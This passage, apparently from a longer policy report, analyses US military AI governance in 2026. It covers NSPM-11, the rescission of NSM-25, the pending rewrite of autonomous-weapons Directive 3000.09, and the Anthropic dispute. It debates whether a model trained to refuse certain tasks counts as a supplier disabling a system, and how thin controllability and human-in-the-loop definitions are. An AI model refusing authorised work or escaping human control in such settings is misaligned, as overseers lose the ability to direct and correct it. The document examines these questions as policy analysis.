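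Parnell also said that the Pentagon had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal. If officials wanted neither use, they had little operational reason to remove the limits immediately, and the dispute was mainly about authority. The posts by Trump and Hegseth support this reading, because both are about who decides how the military fights. Anthropic's argument was also partly about authority, because it wanted its judgment of what Claude could safely do to count.

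Escalation played almost no part in the dispute. Neither Amodei in his statement nor Trump and Hegseth in their posts mentioned it. Amodei worried about American troops and civilians, not about how a rival might respond to a mistaken strike. His point about reliability is still relevant to accidental escalation, because a weapon controlled by an unreliable model could fire by mistake.

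## June 2026: the presidential memorandum and the order to rewrite the weapons directive

On 5 June 2026, three months after Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, President Trump made the Pentagon's position in that dispute policy for every national security agency. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) orders agencies to adopt AI faster and to drop companies whose conduct repeatedly conflicts with his policy. It also cancels NSM-25, Biden's memorandum on the same subject, and gives the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons.

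Trump blamed earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" and for depending on single suppliers. He accused rivals of using military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight". The public text doesn't use the word "human" anywhere else, and it leaves the rules on human judgment over weapons to the directive that Trump wants updated.

### Four pillars and four definitions

Trump grouped his policy under four "pillars". Under the adoption pillar, agencies must find missions that AI can improve, remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and give staff the most advanced models without delay. Under the adaptation pillar, they should start from commercial or open-source AI and build their own only where security or the mission rules out those options. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents faster adoption as a way to meet "surging demand".

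The memorandum's assurance requirements allow agencies to adopt only AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, that operates within the law and government policy, and that has been rigorously tested. Its accountability requirements bar agencies from using AI to censor speech, embed ideological bias or conduct "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance". Commanders and agency heads remain answerable for this at every level.

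Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a shift from putting governance first to putting speed first. That fits adoption and adaptation well, but assurance and accountability do contain restraints, though some fall on suppliers and others only restate existing law. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from the American privacy group EPIC, says the memorandum "pays lip service" to civil liberties. The criticism is fair on surveillance, because a ban on unlawful surveillance does not prevent the lawful purchase of personal records, which Amodei had complained about in February.

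The definitions of the four qualities show how much control the assurance pillar requires. Reliability means performing without failure under given conditions, and robustness means maintaining performance even "outside intended operating conditions". The destroyer in the South China Sea lacked robustness because its engineers had not planned for a drone with a dead engine falling towards the ship. More robust software would have been less likely to classify the fall as an attack.

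Steerability, the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues given objectives, is close to what AI researchers call alignment. If Hegseth meant alignment in that sense when he accepted "imperfect alignment" in January, Trump's steerability requirement is in tension with his position.

Controllability, which matters most for human control, means being able to monitor "the operation and outcomes of a system" and "take corrective action as needed". The Pentagon's 2020 principles had specifically included the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways, but corrective action can come after the harm. Suppose the destroyer's operator realized at 14:01 that the ship had shot down a harmless drone, and then switched its defences to manual. The system would arguably have been controllable, even though a Chinese missile had hit the ship ten seconds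 earlier. The definition also doesn't require the monitor to be a person.

### What suppliers may no longer be able to do

The assurance pillar also contains the rule that most obviously grew out of the Anthropic dispute. Agencies must ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company or adversary can block, disable or degrade an AI system that troops depend on, and that no one can materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval.

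The rule addresses the Pentagon's fear that a supplier's software could fail troops in battle. It concerns what a company can do, so good intentions don't exempt the company. The D.C. Circuit took a similar view in September when it upheld the designation of Anthropic under a different law.

The rule's scope is unclear. On a narrow reading, it covers only remote switches and secret updates, and Anthropic could have complied easily because it could not turn Claude off or change it after delivery. On a broad reading, it also covers a model trained to refuse certain tasks, because the training prevents the model's use for those tasks. The agencies that write the contracts will probably decide which reading applies.

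The rule could also delay fixes. A company that discovered its model was confusing ambulances with missile launchers would need the government's approval before changing it. Requiring approval is sensible because a hurried fix may introduce new errors, but the government would have to give it quickly.

Under Trump's memorandum, agencies must, as far as the law allows, end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the four pillars, even if the company is only a subcontractor. An agency can terminate for convenience, without showing fault, or for default, on the grounds that the supplier failed to perform.

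Crowell's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), a law firm's guide for contractors, describes the targets as AI companies "that wish to limit how the government uses their products". The memorandum's wording is narrower in one respect, because it requires a repeated pattern. It doesn't specify how many incidents make a pattern, but a single refusal during negotiations is hardly one. The wording is also broader, because a company could break the policy in other ways, such as by building ideological bias into a model.

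An agency may keep a banned supplier for up to a year if national security requires it, for example to avoid interrupting an operation. The head of the agency must report each exception to two White House advisers within 30 days. Biden's framework also allowed waivers of up to a year, but those let officials use AI without some of the required safeguards. Officials may need the new exceptions because each ban makes the government more dependent on the remaining suppliers, and Trump had complained about that kind of dependence.

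### What ended with NSM-25

According to Modern Diplomacy's *What Happens When the US Military Puts AI in Charge* (2026), the White House said that NSM-25 had "burdened American AI adoption". Any such burden was recent, because agencies had been required to follow the main safeguards in NSM-25's companion framework for less than 14 months.

Trump rescinded NSM-25 "and associated guidance" without listing that guidance. It must include the framework, because the Biden White House issued it under NSM-25. The 2020 ethical principles, the 2021 memorandum on responsible AI, the 2022 nuclear pledge and Directive 3000.09 all predate NSM-25, so the rescission did not cancel them. But Trump also ordered agencies to bring all their relevant policies into line with his own.

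| What the framework required | What covers the same ground after the rescission |
|---|---|
| Keep a human in the loop for actions critical to informing and executing a president's nuclear decisions | Executing: section 1638 and the 2022 pledge. Informing: the 2022 pledge, unless a new posture review replaces it |
| Do not use AI to estimate civilian casualties without rigorous testing and trained overseers | General duties in NSPM-11 to test AI and train staff |
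| Do not circulate intelligence analysis based solely on AI without a warning | No equivalent in NSPM-11 |
| Assess risks, test realistically and counter automation bias before using targeting software and other high-impact AI | General duties to test and train, until a new governance policy appears |
| Do not use AI to track people solely for exercising their constitutional rights | The Constitution, and the ban on unlawful surveillance |
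| Follow the Political Declaration | The declaration itself, which is not binding |

The framework's nuclear rule was one of its strictest, because agency AI chiefs could not waive it. For example, it would have barred the Air Force from replacing an officer in Stanislav Petrov's position with software that sends attack warnings straight to the president's advisers, if the officer's judgment was critical to what the president was told.

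Since June the objections have been weaker. Judging whether a warning is real comes before the president's decision, so the human-action principle in section 1638 does not cover it, and the section's broader wording on nuclear safeguards is not a prohibition. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 excludes systems that are not weapons, so it would not cover warning software either. That leaves the 2022 pledge, which Trump can replace whenever he issues his own nuclear posture review. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that senators had proposed a ban on letting AI decide whether to use a nuclear weapon, but it had not become law at the time.

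The ban may have disappeared simply because Trump cancelled the whole framework, and NSPM-11 never mentions nuclear weapons, so none of this is evidence that the administration wants AI in nuclear decisions. Trump also ordered a classified annex on "sensitive national security issues", which could restore the ban. A secret ban would bind American officials just as well, but it would do less to reassure Chinese officials in a crisis because they would have no way to know about it.

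The rescission took effect at once, but the replacements were due 90 days later, on about 3 September. Besides the annex, Trump wanted a new policy on governing AI in national security systems. He told the White House budget director and the Committee on National Security Systems, an interagency body, to write it and to stay close to the rules for civilian agencies where appropriate. It is unclear whether the government has issued either document. The annex would be secret. The governance policy matters more to outsiders, because without it the framework's safeguards for targeting software have no government-wide successor.

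### The missing update to Directive 3000.09

Trump's instructions for rewriting the directive are one sentence long. The new version must lead to the "deliberate adoption" of AI that respects commanders' authority and the chain of command, and it must be consistent with the four pillars. He did not tell Hegseth whether to keep the standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment".

NSPM-11 defines the chain of command as a succession of individuals, so software cannot be part of it. This protection is modest, because a commander with the proper authority could launch a swarm and let it choose its own targets without violating the chain of command.

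Observers expected different things from the update. Crowell thought it might "radically" change the American approach to warfare with AI. Rocco welcomed the order in *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*, a statement from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. Michael Horowitz, who led the 2023 revision, told NOTUS that he was not very worried because he trusts the military to put reliability first when it deploys weapons. But commanders learn about failures from testers, and Hegseth had cut the independent testing office by about half.

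No new version appears to have come out by early December 2026, three months after the deadline, though the evidence is incomplete. No official explanation for a delay has surfaced. On 13 August the Department of War's public list of directives, *DoW Issuances*, still gave 25 January 2023 as the date of Directive 3000.09, but the update was not due for another three weeks. On 30 November officials issued a memorandum setting deadlines for a new Autonomous Warfare Command. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes the memorandum and does not mention the directive, but this is weak evidence because a plan for a headquarters would not necessarily cover weapons reviews.

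The Pentagon could have issued the update without publishing it, but it would be hard to hide completely. Its list of directives includes some that the public cannot open and one whose title is secret, so a restricted version should still appear there with a new date. The defense secretary must also notify the congressional defense committees within 30 days of any change. If Hegseth had met the deadline, they should have heard by early October.

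Until a new version takes effect, the 2023 text remains in force, because an order to update a directive does not suspend it. When the update does appear, these are the clauses to compare:

| Clause in the 2023 directive | Pressure to change it |
|---|---|
| Commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" | NSPM-11 asks for respect for the chain of command, which a looser standard could satisfy |
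| Senior officials approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding | NSPM-11 tells agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment |
| AI in weapons follows the five ethical principles, including "equitable" | Hegseth rejected "equitable AI" in January |
| Services and testers watch for changes in a weapon that call for more testing | Hegseth wants drone software retrained nightly |
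| The rules apply only to weapon systems | CSIS wants them to cover software that selects targets |

The monitoring clause makes the services and the Pentagon's research and testing chiefs responsible for noticing when a redesigned weapon needs new tests. This is the closest current policy comes to addressing nightly retraining. A rewrite meant to speed things up could easily drop the clause, but a careful drafter could strengthen it by specifying how much a model may change before it must be retested.

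NSPM-11 also requires Hegseth to review the directive every year. Horowitz told Breaking Defense in 2023 that the department had to reissue, update or cancel its directives every ten years. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, argued for a faster cycle, telling NOTUS that new technology can make an AI policy obsolete within six months. But complex weapons take years to build, so a company might pass the first senior review under one set of rules and face another at the second. Each annual review also gives officials a chance to loosen the standard a little.

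One plausible innocent reason for delay is that the update was due a month before the testing methods its reviewers would want to use, although no official is known to have offered this explanation. Trump gave the Pentagon and the intelligence director 120 days, until 3 October, to propose standard methods for testing AI. He also ordered a plan for an AI test range by 3 September, if Congress provides the money. The 2025 Action Plan had recommended a similar proving ground without a deadline.

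### The new targeting doctrine

In April, before NSPM-11, the Pentagon approved a revision of its joint targeting doctrine that describes a larger role for machines. The doctrine sets the procedures for deciding what American forces fire at. Bloomberg revealed the revision in late June, in the report that NDTV carried. The text is unclassified, but the only edition available to the public dates from 2018.

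A new chapter on the future of targeting contains the passages about AI that starts actions while people monitor it and about a possible need for complete autonomy. Bloomberg called the document the most explicit sign yet that the Pentagon is focused on removing humans from life-and-death decisions. That description goes further than the quoted passages, which say only that such systems "may" be needed. A Joint Staff spokesperson said the revision came out of a multi-year process, so some of the work may have begun under Biden.

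The doctrine doesn't authorize any weapon that was previously forbidden. The 2023 directive already allows weapons that fire by themselves, with or without human supervision, provided they get any required approvals. The doctrine is more likely to matter because officers trained to expect AI that initiates attacks will write plans around it and ask for weapons that can carry out those plans.

The doctrine also tells the military to "exercise caution to avoid over-reliance on AI output without human oversight", and an appendix says that automation cannot replace human thinking. Commanders remain responsible for obeying the law of war. The doctrine says that decisions made with AI require "unambiguous ethical guidelines", but it does not provide any. Biden's framework had contained some rules of that kind, but Trump cancelled it two months after the doctrine was approved. The update to Directive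 3000.09 would be an obvious place for new guidelines.

More AI might prevent some mistakes. Early in the Iran war, a strike on an elementary school in Minab, beside a Revolutionary Guard naval base, killed an estimated 120 children. NOTUS writes that the United States hit the girls' school by mistake, reportedly because outdated data labelled it a military facility. Targeting experts told Bloomberg that software could automatically compare a target with public sources such as Google Maps and flag anything odd for a person to examine. Such a check would take seconds and might have flagged the school.

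### "Always in the loop"

While the update was pending, a Pentagon official told NOTUS that department policies ensure "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions". Bloomberg had received almost the same sentence in June. The official also said that, under Directive 3000.09, "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities".

The Department of Defense directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" but does not require a person to approve each engagement. Its senior review exists for weapons that can attack without that approval. When a destroyer's defences are set to automatic, for example, the operator is only "on the loop", which means supervising the system and being able to intervene.

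The official may have meant something weaker. If the "critical operational decision" is the decision to activate a weapon, then a human is in the loop even if the weapon is a swarm that spends the next hour choosing its own targets. Or the official may have meant that American forces have not yet used an offensive weapon that picks its own targets, which would not rule out using one later.

The same official said that responsibility for the lawful use of AI rests with the operator and the chain of command, not the software. That assigns blame after a bad strike without establishing whether the operator had a real chance to prevent it. According to NOTUS, Claude reportedly helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the Iran campaign, an average of one every 86 seconds. The average doesn't measure how long anyone spent on a target, because many officers shared the work and may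 have examined some targets days earlier. But even an officer with enough time can approve a strike on a school if the only record he has lists it as a military building.

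## Which escalation warnings disappeared, and whether this breaks with Biden's policy

Trump cancelled Biden's memorandum, NSM-25, in June 2026, but neither it nor its replacement names escalation between states as a risk of AI. Neither do the Pentagon's AI strategies of 2023 and January 2026. Most of the warnings that disappeared were in a broader defence strategy and in the rules that accompanied NSM-25. The larger change was in how officials weighed the danger of acting too slowly against the danger of acting wrongly.

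### Counting words in four documents

The fairest comparison is between documents of the same kind. The Department of Defense's *Data, Analytics, and Artificial Intelligence Adoption Strategy* (2023) and Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 are both Pentagon plans for adopting AI. The White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), or NSM-25, and Trump's NSPM-11 are both presidential memoranda to the national security agencies. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 fits neither pair because it deals with the whole economy. Its main parts never discuss escalation between states.

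The counts below cover the public texts. They treat "responsibility" and "unintentional" as different words from "responsible" and "unintended".

| | 2023 adoption strategy (Biden) | January 2026 AI strategy (Trump) | NSM-25 (Biden) | NSPM-11 (Trump) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length in characters, roughly | 55,000 | 16,000 | 74,000 | 19,000 |
| Escalate, escalation | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Stability | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
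| Unintended | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Human judgment | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Oversight | 1 | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| Responsible, responsibly | 24 | 2 | 22 | 3 |
| Speed | 10 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Lethal, lethality | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

In these figures, Hegseth's memorandum is the only one of the four documents that mentions escalation, but it uses "escalate" only for passing problems up the hierarchy. If an office refuses to share data, Emil Michael may "remediate or escalate to the Deputy Secretary", and the Barrier Removal Board may escalate whatever is blocking a project. The word "human" appears once, in the phrase "human flourishing", which Hegseth quotes from Trump's executive order of January 2025. "Responsible" appears twice, once in the heading of the passage that redefines responsible AI and once in assigning a job.

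Trump uses the word "oversight" three times in NSPM-11, but he mentions human oversight only when he accuses rivals of neglecting it. The accusation implies that American forces do better, but Trump does not tell any agency to provide human oversight. In the other two uses, he promises "rigorous oversight" while the government buys and deploys AI faster, and "enhanced oversight" of suppliers that agencies keep under an exception.

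Some of the Biden word counts are just as misleading. Of the six uses of "oversight" in NSM-25, only one clearly concerns people overseeing AI, and another is in the title of a policy on dangerous pathogens. In the 2023 strategy, both uses of "unintended" refer to bias, and "stability" means that software keeps working.

The documents also differ in length, so rates are more comparable than raw counts. Per 10,000 characters, "responsible" and "responsibly" appear about 4.3 times in the 2023 strategy and 1.3 times in Hegseth's. In the presidential memoranda, the rate falls from 3.0 to 1.6. These drops are large enough to be meaningful, but the absence of "unintended" from NSPM-11 is not, because at NSM-25's rate the expected count in a text that short is only 0.5. The difference is clearer for "race", which Hegseth's strategy uses five times in six pages, including once in "AI arms race".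 The two Biden documents never use the word, though together they are eight times as long.

Searching a document for one word can miss a subject that it describes in other words. Trump never used the word "speed" in NSPM-11, but he used "accelerate" four times and wanted staff to get the best models "without delay".

Hegseth's silence on Directive 3000.09 does not repeal it, and until the Pentagon replaces the directive, that silence is not good evidence that he has abandoned its standard of human judgment. Hicks reissued the directive in January 2023, yet her adoption strategy, which the Pentagon cleared for publication five months later, never uses the phrase "human judgment." She had no need to repeat the standard in a plan about data and software.

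This comparison also can't account for classified text. NSM-25 and the January strategy both have classified annexes, and Trump ordered one for NSPM-11. Any of them could discuss escalation at length.

### What Biden's documents had said about escalation

An escalation warning, in the strict sense, names escalation or the unintended use of force as a risk and calls for a way to reduce it. Two items in NSM-25's list of risks come close. The first is "unintended risks to human life or property", which agency heads had to reduce. That phrase is broad enough to cover a missile fired at a falling drone, but also a driverless truck that hits a fence. The second is operators who do not understand a system well enough to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", the standard in the weapons directive.

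The most direct concern about being misread appears in a passage of NSM-25 on chemical and biological weapons. Biden told several departments to plan secret tests of whether AI could help someone make such weapons, with safeguards so that nobody would "misconstrue" the tests as work on offensive weapons. His drafters therefore understood that a foreign government might mistake a defensive act for a hostile one, but they applied the idea to laboratories, not to drone swarms or targeting software.

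NSM-25 also gave the State Department 120 days to write a strategy for promoting international rules on AI. The deadline, 21 February 2025, fell a month after Biden left office. The strategy had to include "guidance on engaging with competitors". Talking to competitors is one of the few ways to learn which acts they would treat as an attack, though this instruction was not itself an escalation warning. In NSPM-11, Trump asked the State Department for a strategy to engage "allies and partners" on threats from foreign AI, but the public text contains no equivalent instruction about competitors.

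NSM-25's companion framework had more to do with escalation, but only through one rule, which banned removing humans from critical steps in nuclear decisions. PBS's *New AI rules for national security agencies balance tech's promise* summarized this as a ban on any system that would "automate the deployment of nuclear weapons". The framework didn't present the rule as a way to control escalation, but that would have been its main effect in a crisis.

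The 2023 adoption strategy contains no escalation warning. The closest passage is a question in an appendix on data quality, about whether users can rely on data without flawed assumptions leading to "potentially fatal outcomes". Where the strategy discusses war between states, it presents faster adoption as a way to strengthen deterrence.

The next table shows what had happened to the wording most relevant to escalation by early December 2026.

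| Wording | Where it stood | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| New technologies complicate escalation | 2022 National Defense Strategy | The Pentagon replaced the strategy in January 2026 |
| Agencies may not remove humans from critical steps in nuclear decisions | NSM-25's companion framework | Trump cancelled it in June 2026; the 2022 nuclear pledge remains |
| Agencies must reduce unintended risks to life | NSM-25 | Trump cancelled it in June 2026 |
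| Diplomats need guidance on engaging competitors about AI | NSM-25 | Trump cancelled it in June 2026 |
| Designers must reduce the chance of unintended engagements | Directive 3000.09 | Apparently still in force, with an update overdue |
| AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards | Section 1638 | Still in force |

The directive's rules on "unintended engagements", the clearest warning about the unintended use of force, remain in place. Like NSM-25, they don't address how a rival might respond to a mistaken attack.

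### The defence strategies of 2022 and 2026

The National Defense Strategy, which sets priorities for the whole Pentagon, was released in October 2022 with the Nuclear Posture Review. It warned that fast-changing technologies were complicating escalation. It also identified new problems for strategic stability, a condition in which no nuclear-armed state sees an advantage in striking first or fears being struck first. Its examples were weapons such as hypersonic missiles and anti-satellite systems, so even this warning was not mainly about AI.

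The Pentagon released the next National Defense Strategy on 23 January 2026, two weeks after Hegseth signed the AI strategy (McBrien, *Trump Administration Releases 2026 National Defense Strategy*, 2026). The document is 34 pages long (ExecutiveGov, *DOW Unveils 2026 National Defense Strategy, Outlining Homeland Defense, China Deterrence Priorities*, 2026).

According to Defence Industry Europe's *U.S. Department of War publishes National Defense Strategy 2026* (2026), the strategy's introduction says that in January 2025 regional wars were in danger of spreading, perhaps into "a third world war, as President Trump himself warned". It blames earlier leaders, claiming they squandered American advantages by opening the borders, neglecting the Monroe Doctrine and fighting long wars that delayed modernization.

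The new strategy therefore still covers escalation, but its introduction gives a different cause. The 2022 passage was about technology making a crisis harder to manage, which can lead to accidental or inadvertent escalation, whereas the 2026 introduction is about weakness tempting enemies to escalate deliberately by attacking. Its answer, "peace through strength", is the standard remedy for deliberate escalation, but strength does much less to prevent accidental escalation, such as when a sensor mistakes a stalled drone for an attack.

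The Department of War's *2026 National Defense Strategy* (2026) also promises to deter China "through strength, not confrontation", which suggests concern about provoking Beijing as well as about looking weak. But the captain of the destroyer in the South China Sea wasn't seeking a confrontation either when he and the captain of the frigate switched their defences to automatic.

### The case for a break

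Trump's officials and critics agree that he broke sharply with Biden's policy, and each side has a reason to stress the break. Trump wanted credit for removing "undue bureaucracy", while EPIC accused him of removing guardrails. Small Wars Journal gives the most useful account. It finds that Trump kept Biden's language on accountability and civil liberties but dropped several layers of pre-deployment review. In its view, he assumes that agencies can pursue speed and safety at the same time, instead of finishing each check before starting the next step.

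The best evidence for a break is how officials rank the risks. NSM-25 described two dangers without ranking them. The United States could lose ground to competitors if it moved too slowly, and "harmful outcomes could occur even without malicious intent" if its systems lacked protections. Hegseth told the Pentagon to accept that moving too slowly was the greater risk. Trump's NSPM-11 is less explicit, but it says little about how American AI might cause harm. The word "risk" appears twice, once about exceptions for suppliers and once about keeping AI systems secure.

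Hegseth also told officials to approach "risk tradeoffs" and "other subjective questions as if we were at war". This matters for escalation because a mistaken shot can do more harm in peacetime. In the earlier destroyer example, the harm from a wrong shot included the missiles the other side might fire in return. An official who assumes that the enemy is already firing can leave most of that harm out, which in the example would lower the threshold for firing from a 50 per cent chance of attack to 10 per cent. Hegseth was writing about testing, contracts and data sharing, not about when to fire, but engineers would check during testing whether a threshold suits peacetime.

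Hegseth and Trump also ordered officials to bring older guidance into line, so the omission of escalation warnings has some practical effect. Suppose a Pentagon lawyer is revising a manual that tells commanders to consider how an adversary will interpret an automated response. NSPM-11 doesn't require her to delete that advice. But if a colleague cites Trump's adoption pillar to argue that the advice is an unnecessary barrier to rapid deployment, she can respond only with general requirements that AI be reliable and controllable.

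Trump also cancelled procedures that helped people inside the government find problems. NSM-25 required agencies to keep a yearly inventory of their high-impact AI and to include safety and civil liberties officials in decisions about it. It also required protection for whistleblowers, and Breaking Defense notes that the companion framework gave staff channels for reporting faults. Small Wars Journal points out that Trump set up no dedicated body or reporting requirement to enforce NSPM-11's bans on censorship, ideological bias and unauthorized surveillance. If the governance policy he ordered exists, it may restore some of these procedures, since it is supposed to include reporting requirements.

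The case for a break with Biden's policy is weakest on autonomous weapons, because the Pentagon does not appear to have updated Directive 3000.09. Small Wars Journal expected an update to keep "human-in-the-loop requirements for lethal systems", but the directive never contained such a requirement, so a new version without one would not be a change.

### The case for continuity

Michael Horowitz, who led the 2023 revision of the directive, makes the main argument for continuity with Biden's policy. In Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* (2026), he finds "more continuity than change" in NSPM-11 and dismisses the White House's attack on NSM-25 as rhetoric. He notes that both presidents made commanders answerable for AI through a human chain of command, and that officials already expected to update the directive. Horowitz worked in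 Biden's Pentagon, so he has little reason to flatter Trump. But he assesses only NSPM-11, and the sharpest language about risk is in Hegseth's memorandum.

His co-author, Vinh Nguyen, was the first chief responsible AI officer at the National Security Agency. He describes NSPM-11 as "neither deregulation nor acceleration", and thinks it requires both speed and safeguards. Trump does ask for both, but he also wrote that agencies "shall accelerate AI adoption", which makes "nor acceleration" hard to defend. The White House's fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), also promises both faster adoption and "responsible use".

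Testing policy has changed less than Nguyen suggests. He contrasts Biden, who sent advanced models to a civilian standards institute for voluntary tests, with Trump, who has brought testing inside the national security agencies. But NSM-25 stated that the institute was not responsible for judging whether a model suited national security work. The agency that wanted to use the model already had that responsibility.

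Hicks's 2023 adoption strategy is better evidence than either expert's article. It calls for deployment times "measured in hours or days, not months or years" and encourages staff to "embrace risk and learn by doing". It proposes managing the risks "not by flawless forecasting, but by continuous deployment". One of its goals is to "remove policy barriers", and its conclusion includes the sentence "We cannot afford to wait". Without a date, a reader could easily attribute these lines to Hegseth. The word "speed" also appears at similar rates, about 1.8 times per 10,000 characters in Hicks's strategy and 2.5 times in Hegseth's.

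Hegseth kept much of Hicks's method for adopting AI quickly but removed several of her conditions. In her strategy, the full name of the goal about policy barriers begins with "strengthen governance". The strategy also included test experts in the continuous exchange between developers and users, and it gave a clear path to wide use only to products that had succeeded in "rigorous testing". An official quoted in the Department of Defense's *DOD Releases AI Adoption Strategy* (2023) spoke of integrating AI "responsibly and at speed". Hegseth listed testing and certification among the possible blockers and created a board that could waive internal rules.

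The legal argument for continuity is sound but limited. Directive 3000.09 allowed autonomous weapons before Trump returned to office, and its standard of human judgment still appears to be in force. Section 1638 and the statutory duty to notify Congress also remain. But neither statute requires human judgment before a destroyer fires at a drone, so they would not preserve that standard if Hegseth removed it from the directive.

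### Where each argument succeeds

In early December 2026, US policy on autonomous weapons was better described as a continuation of Biden's than a break with it, because the same directive still applied. Trump's order to rewrite the directive could change that, but the order is weak evidence of what the new version will contain.

The case for a break with Biden's policy is stronger for software that recommends targets. Trump cancelled the safeguards in Biden's framework, and unless a successor policy exists, agencies have only NSPM-11's much less specific duties to test and train. American forces used this kind of AI more heavily than any other kind in 2026, in the campaign against Iran.

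Priorities also changed from Biden's, mainly at the Pentagon, where Hegseth accepted more risk of error to gain speed. Trump's memorandum is closer to Biden's than to Hegseth's on this point, because it requires AI to be reliable and controllable as well as quickly available.

On escalation, the two administrations' AI documents have more in common than either side of the debate suggests. Neither Biden's documents nor Trump's public ones contain any instruction to consider how China would react to a mistake by an American machine. The actual losses were the framework's nuclear ban, the instruction to prepare for engagement with competitors and the broader warning in the 2022 defence strategy.

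Horowitz also doubts whether anyone trusts this White House to carry out a responsible AI policy, which counts against his own side. He argues that human accountability works only if the people enforcing it respect institutional checks. Hegseth's cuts to the Pentagon's independent testing office give his doubt some support.

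## The second half of 2026: a new command, Congress and the auditors

Until mid-2026, Hegseth tried to move faster mainly by sending orders to offices that already had other work. That summer he created an office solely to field drones and other autonomous systems quickly, and in September he told that office to prepare a new four-star command. Congress had begun drafting its own rules for autonomous weapons, and its auditors checked how well the Pentagon was following existing rules.

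### One manager for drones

On 29 June Hegseth put most of the Pentagon's drones under a single official. The Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (2026) covers small and medium drones, uncrewed boats and ground vehicles, defences against drones, and the software that lets machines swarm. It excludes the largest drones and existing major programmes.

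The manager decides when a programme may move to its next stage, can order changes to the services' drone budgets, sets safety certification standards, oversees operational tests and judges when a system is ready for mass production. Hegseth wrote that "speed of execution is paramount", and combining these powers should get drones to troops sooner, because a unit's complaint can go to someone who controls the money. But it also weakens a check, because the person who may halt the fielding of any system, as far as the law allows, is also responsible for delivering it.

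The memorandum also affects the overdue update to Directive 3000.09, although it does not mention the directive. The under secretary for policy still leads on policy but must now coordinate anything about unmanned systems with the manager. A new executive board advises the manager. Its members include the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs and the under secretaries for acquisition and research, who all take part in the directive's senior reviews. The under secretary for policy, who must approve most autonomous weapons at both stages of review, is not listed as a member, though the deputy secretary may add members.

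In April the Pentagon asked for about $54 billion in fiscal 2027 for its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which the manager now oversees, according to the law blog Inside Government Contracts. That is roughly 240 times the $226 million or so the group had previously received. In all, drone and counter-drone requests totalled nearly $74 billion. Congress had not granted the money by mid-November, six weeks into the fiscal year. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) was still preparing to debate a 15 November draft of its defence spending bill.

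### Project Agincourt

Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September, in a speech to troops at Quantico, Virginia. It is due to be set up by 1 October 2027. Until then, Project Agincourt will prepare for it. Hegseth named the project after the 1415 battle in which English longbowmen beat a larger French army. The project's leaders are Owen West, a former Marine and Goldman Sachs energy trader who took leave from running the Defense Innovation Unit, and Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL senior chief who has developed unmanned systems.

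In a memorandum issued that day, Hegseth gave the project to the drone manager's office. According to the National Law Review, the office must write the plan for the command, recommend how to divide investment among the services, and coordinate with them on staff and equipment. It must also test a new way of buying weapons that connects operators directly with developers and manufacturers. The office should stay small, with the services still spending most of the money.

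Hegseth calls the new method "warfighting acquisition". Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026) reports that units would get more say over what to buy, and that the Pentagon would test systems in realistic exercises and, when possible, in combat. Combat will show better than any test range whether a drone can survive jamming, but errors such as mistaking fishing boats for missile boats should be found before then. Directive 3000.09 still requires realistic testing before the military fields an autonomous weapon, so under current policy combat trials can add to those tests but can't lawfully replace them unless the deputy secretary waives the senior review.

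West and Strasiser explained their approach in an open letter in October. A Pentagon release, *Pentagon's Project Agincourt Unveils Roadmap for Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026), says they will measure success by how fast a battlefield problem gets a working solution that can be produced in quantity. This resembles the "deployment velocity" in Hegseth's January strategy. The letter also includes a caution that the strategy lacked. *Project Agincourt Outlines Path for New Autonomous Warfare Command and Industry Role*, in The Ritz Herald, quotes them as writing that "Urgency does not excuse imprecision" and reports their promise that evidence would decide which systems to expand and which to cut. Whether that promise helps with escalation depends on what they count as evidence. A swarm that destroys every target in an exercise would pass, even if nobody had asked how a Chinese commander would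 react to it.

On 1 October Adam Telle, the acting Army secretary, ordered a new Futures and Autonomous Systems Command and more career posts in robotics. The National Law Review lists the systems he wants sooner, by fiscal 2028, which begins in October 2027. They include autonomous artillery and missile fire, combat vehicles and reconnaissance. A self-steering supply boat would raise few questions under the weapons directive, but autonomous artillery and missile fire would need both senior reviews if the software picks the targets.

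Hegseth also created Project Meridian to study future warfare. Its leaders are Elon Musk of SpaceX, Palmer Luckey of the drone maker Anduril and Newt Gingrich, a former speaker of the House. They are to identify gaps in American capabilities and propose solutions by 28 January 2027, according to MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command*. Musk and Luckey know the technology well, but their companies could sell the solutions.

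### What the command needs from Congress

Hegseth wants the command to have "service-like authorities", meaning some of the Army's or Navy's powers to buy equipment and develop their own specialists. He can grant only some of these powers himself.

| What the command needs | Who can provide it |
|---|---|
| Legal existence as a combatant command | The president, under existing law, with notice to Congress within 60 days |
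| A four-star commander | The president, with Senate confirmation |
| Its own budget and buying powers, like those of Special Operations Command | Probably Congress, through legislation |
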